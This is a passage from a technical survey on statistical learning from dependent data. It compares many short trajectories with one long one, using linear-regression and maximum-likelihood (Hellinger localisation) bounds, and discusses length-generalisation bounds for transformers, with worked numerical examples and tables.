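The proof controls both parts together with a concentration inequality for Markov chains. Changing one token affects its own loss and up to ρ later predictions, which produces the factor 1 + 2ρ. A refined bound removes this factor by using the mixing time of the whole context window. But overlapping windows share tokens, so this mixing time is at least ρ, and the bound still grows at least as fast as √ρ. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) also relies on mixing, using a variance bound that is inversely proportional to a version of the spectral gap.

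The results for Markov and hidden Markov chains show that predicting the continuation of a trajectory needs no mixing. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* describes the factor √τ as a fundamental penalty for memory, which is therefore too broad a claim for next-symbol prediction in general. Also, as with least squares, a large generalisation gap doesn't imply a large excess risk.

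The paper's experiments vary the context length. In small transformers trained on children's stories, increasing the context from 2 to 128 tokens lowered both training and test loss over most of the range, while the gap between them widened. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, the test loss fell from about 0.82 to 0.73 nats at a context of 32 and then rose slightly, while the gap grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. The experiments didn't vary the mixing time with everything else held fixed, so they provide no direct evidence for the factor √τ.

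## When are several trajectories better than one long one?

Many data sets consist of separate sequences, such as the millions of documents used to train a language model or a robot's repeated attempts at the same task. Together, m independent trajectories of length T contain mT observations, the same number as one trajectory of length mT. But each restart draws a new starting state, which helps most if the process varies too little within a single run.

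### A process frozen at its starting value

In the extreme case, every input X_t in a trajectory is a copy of the same standard normal vector in d dimensions. Let the target be θ·X_t + W_t, where the noise W_t is drawn anew at every step and has variance σ².

A single trajectory provides information about θ only along the direction of X_1. With d = 10, the shortest weight vector that fits the data has excess risk of about 0.9‖θ‖², however long the trajectory is.

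With m trajectories, the T targets in each one average to a single observation with noise variance σ²/T. This leaves a regression on m independent Gaussian inputs, whose excess risk is

σ²d/(T(m − d − 1)), for m > d + 1.

With d = 10, σ² = 1 and 100 trajectories of 100 steps, the excess risk is 0.0011, compared with 0.0010 for 10,000 independent inputs. Copying the inputs raises the risk only slightly because the noise is new each time. If the noise were copied too, the risk would be 0.11. The number of trajectories must also be well above d. Twelve trajectories of 833 steps contain almost as many observations, but their excess risk is 0.012.

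### Two simple reductions

The simplest way to analyse such data is to treat each trajectory as one example. If a correct model has p parameters, standard theory for independent data then gives an error of order p/m, which doesn't depend on T.

One can also join the trajectories end to end and apply a theorem for a single sequence. Observations at least T steps apart come from different trajectories, so the joined sequence has a mixing time of at most T. Without further assumptions, the effective sample size is mT/T = m, which gives an error of p/m again. If each trajectory mixes in τ steps, the error improves to τp/(mT), up to logarithmic factors, but the mixing time remains in the leading term.

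For the frozen process with 100 trajectories of 100 steps, both reductions give an error of order 0.1, about 90 times the actual excess risk.

### Linear regression from many trajectories

Tu and colleagues prove the better rate for linear regression with martingale difference noise. They require each trajectory to vary enough in every direction. Specifically, the probability that the average of (v·X_t)² over a trajectory falls below ε times its expected value must be at most (cε)^α for every direction v and every ε > 0, where c and α are constants. This condition applies to the trajectory as a whole, so the inputs inside it can depend on each other in any way. The frozen process satisfies it with α = 1/2.

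If m is at least a constant times d, least squares then has an expected excess risk of order

σ²d/(mT)

on new trajectories no longer than the training ones. This matches the rate for mT independent examples.

The result covers every linear system with Gaussian shocks that reach all directions within T steps, including explosive systems. If a system consists of two copies of the same explosive process, least squares fails on a single trajectory because the trajectory grows along one line. But each new trajectory grows along a different line, so several together cover all directions.

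To separate the effect of dependence from that of growing states, Tu and colleagues compare against inputs drawn independently at each time step from the trajectory's distribution at that step, the same kind of baseline as in Ziemann and Tu's simulation. With enough trajectories, learning from dependent data has the same rate as this baseline. When the number of trajectories m is below about d, the worst-case risk for linear systems at the edge of stability is about d/m times the baseline's, up to logarithmic factors.

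Even independent inputs don't guarantee a good rate. If their variance doubles at every step and m is much smaller than d, the risk is at least of order 2^(cd/m)/T for some constant c. The test error depends mostly on the largest inputs, which come at the end of each sequence, and a few sequences contain too few of them to cover every direction.

Tu and colleagues also simulated five-dimensional linear systems with 50-step trajectories and spectral radii from 0.98 to 1.02. The ratio of the risk to the baseline's risk depended strongly on the spectral radius when there were fewer than five trajectories, but the ratios quickly converged with more than five.

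### Splitting a fixed number of observations

These results seem to favour many short trajectories, but splitting the data also shortens the trajectories used for testing. To compare different splits fairly, one has to fix the test length T′. Let N = mT be the total number of observations. For diagonalisable systems with spectral radius at most one and noise in every direction, the bounds of Tu and colleagues give a worst-case risk of order

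(σ²d/N) · max(1, dT′/N, mT′/N),

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the system's matrices. With d = 10, σ² = 1 and N = 10,000, this gives the following risks, ignoring constants:

| Trajectories | Length of each | Risk if T′ = T | Risk if T′ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

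At a test length of 1,000, one long trajectory is about as good as ten shorter ones and better than a hundred. In a random walk, for instance, short training trajectories don't reach the large states that a long test trajectory does.

If the trajectories mix, the burn-in depends mainly on the total number of observations, mT. Tu and colleagues show that mT of order τd is enough, up to logarithmic factors, even when m is small. Restarts can still shorten the wait for a rare state, but only if some of them begin in that state.

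In the earlier two-state chain, one stationary trajectory of 10,000 steps misses the rare state with probability 0.36. If each trajectory starts from the stationary distribution, 100 trajectories of 100 steps all miss it with probability 0.14, and 1,000 trajectories of 10 steps with probability 0.00002. But if every trajectory starts in the common state, 100 trajectories of 100 steps all miss it with probability 0.37, so restarting there doesn't help.

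### Hellinger localisation

The proof for linear regression relies on the formula for least squares. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* gives a method for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed trajectories most probable. The squared Hellinger distance between two densities p and q is the integral of (√p − √q)². The method uses it to compare the distributions of whole trajectories, in five steps:

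1. Treat each trajectory as one independent draw. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true trajectory distributions. For a model with p parameters, the bound is usually of order p log(mT)/m.
2. Bound how much the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood fluctuate, relative to the Fisher information. The Fisher information I measures how quickly the distribution of a trajectory changes with the parameters.
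3. Use these bounds to show that the estimate is close enough to the truth for the squared Hellinger distance to be approximately ¼(θ̂ − θ)ᵀI(θ̂ − θ). Information adds up over time steps, so I usually grows in proportion to T. Dividing the bound from step 1 by I therefore gives a squared parameter error of order p log(mT)/(mT).
4. Check that the Fisher information changes by at most half between the estimate and the true parameters, so that the final bound can use its value at the true parameters.
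5. Combine the steps. With Ī = I/T, the result is that (θ̂ − θ)ᵀĪ(θ̂ − θ) is at most of order p log(mT/δ)/(mT), with probability at least 1 − δ.

Apart from the logarithm, this is the error that the limiting normal distribution predicts for the particular process, so the rate is nearly instance-optimal. The estimate maximises the likelihood over a fine grid of parameters, and the model class must contain the true process.

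The toy weather model shows how step 3 gains the factor of T. Suppose the probability of repeating the previous day's weather is either 0.95 or 0.94. The squared Hellinger distance between the two models is about 0.0005 for one transition and 0.05 for a trajectory of 100 transitions. The same bound on the distance therefore gives a much tighter bound on the parameter when the trajectories are longer.

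The number of trajectories, m, must be large enough for the approximation in step 3 to hold. If the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters, m only has to grow like a power of log T. Otherwise it has to grow roughly in proportion to T, which is probably an artefact of the proof. Even in the concave case, the requirement can be much too strict. For the weather model, m has to be about 440 times a logarithm, ignoring constants, but counting transitions shows that a total of about 21 times a logarithm is enough.

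### Processes that one trajectory cannot reveal

Several trajectories are better, for example, when the data come from a mixture of two Markov chains. Suppose each weather station lies in one of two climates, chosen by an unrecorded coin flip. Each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.95 in one climate and 0.8 in the other. However long one station's record is, you can't learn the other climate's probability from it. The process isn't even α-mixing, because the first few days provide some information about the climate, and the climate affects the weather forever.

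Maximum likelihood estimates both probabilities with a squared error of order log(mT)/(mT). Each record must be long enough to identify its climate, and the number of stations must be at least of order T, up to logarithms. An earlier algorithm has a slower rate of 1/(mT^(2/3)), but it needs fewer and shorter records. It is also computationally efficient, while maximum likelihood requires maximising a non-concave function.

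Another application is regression of the form X_{t+1} = M(X_t)θ + W_t, where M is a known function and the noise has a known density that needn't be Gaussian. If that density is log-concave, as it is for a smoothed Laplace distribution, on the order of p trajectories are enough, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the process. The method also covers a system with sinusoidal dynamics and a simple sequence model with linear attention.

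The method works poorly for unstable linear systems. Small changes in the matrix A can greatly change the distribution of an explosive trajectory, so the logarithm in the bound grows in proportion to T and the rate worsens to 1/m. At the edge of stability, the required number of trajectories grows as a power of T. The least-squares analysis avoids both problems because it measures errors relative to the observed inputs.

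### When short sequences hide the behaviour

Restarting too often can keep behaviour that takes time to develop out of the training data. Suppose the correct output for a string of letters is 0 until the letter *a* has appeared ten times, and 1 from then on. The output for a string of nine letters is always 0, so adding more such strings doesn't help distinguish this rule from one that always outputs 0.

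*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies this problem for transformers with fixed numerical precision and no positional encodings. Any comparison between two such transformers passes through a limited number of stages and can't return to an earlier one. So there is a length C such that any two of these transformers that agree on every string of up to C letters also agree on all longer strings.

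They then consider N random training strings of length up to K, with letters drawn uniformly from an alphabet of size s. The learner chooses a transformer that fits all the training outputs exactly, and the target is also a transformer. With high probability, its error rate on strings of any maximum length M ≥ K is at most

(s/(s − 1)) · B/(N · a(K)).

B depends on the size of the models and the allowed failure probability. a(K) is the probability that a particular letter appears at least C times among K random letters. If K is less than C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee. At K = C, a(K) is s^(−C), so the required number of strings is proportional to s^C. Once K is large enough for a(K) to be close to one, longer strings help little and the number of strings matters more.

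In the example with ten appearances of *a*, a(K) with C = 10 is exactly the probability that a string of K letters distinguishes the two rules. With a two-letter alphabet and 12,000 letters of training data, the number of useful strings varies as follows:

| Length of each string | Number of strings | Probability that a string is useful | Expected useful strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,333 | 0 | 0 |
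| 10 | 1,200 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 800 | 0.15 | 121 |
| 25 | 480 | 0.89 | 425 |
| 40 | 300 | 0.9997 | 300 |

Lengthening the strings from 10 to 15 letters increases the expected number of useful strings a hundredfold, even though there are fewer strings in total. Beyond about 25 letters, the expected number falls. Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N and a(K) for some targets and input distributions. Their experiments, including tests on strings five times as long as the training strings, support the predicted advantage of longer training strings.

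The threshold C is too large to guide the training of real language models. One of its two formulas contains the number of representable values raised to the power d + 1, where d is the size of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and d = 64, this term is about 10^313. The other formula can be much smaller for a tiny alphabet, but it is also enormous for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

These bounds concern extrapolation to longer inputs, while the 1/(mT) rates for regression concern excess risk on trajectories no longer than the training ones. For strings with the same length distribution as the training data, the error bound of Henry and colleagues falls as 1/N, and longer strings don't improve it. Each string counts as one example in this bound, unlike in the token-level bounds for language models. Low excess risk on short strings doesn't guarantee extrapolation. For example, the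 rule that always outputs 0 has zero excess risk on strings of nine letters but is wrong on almost every string of 100.
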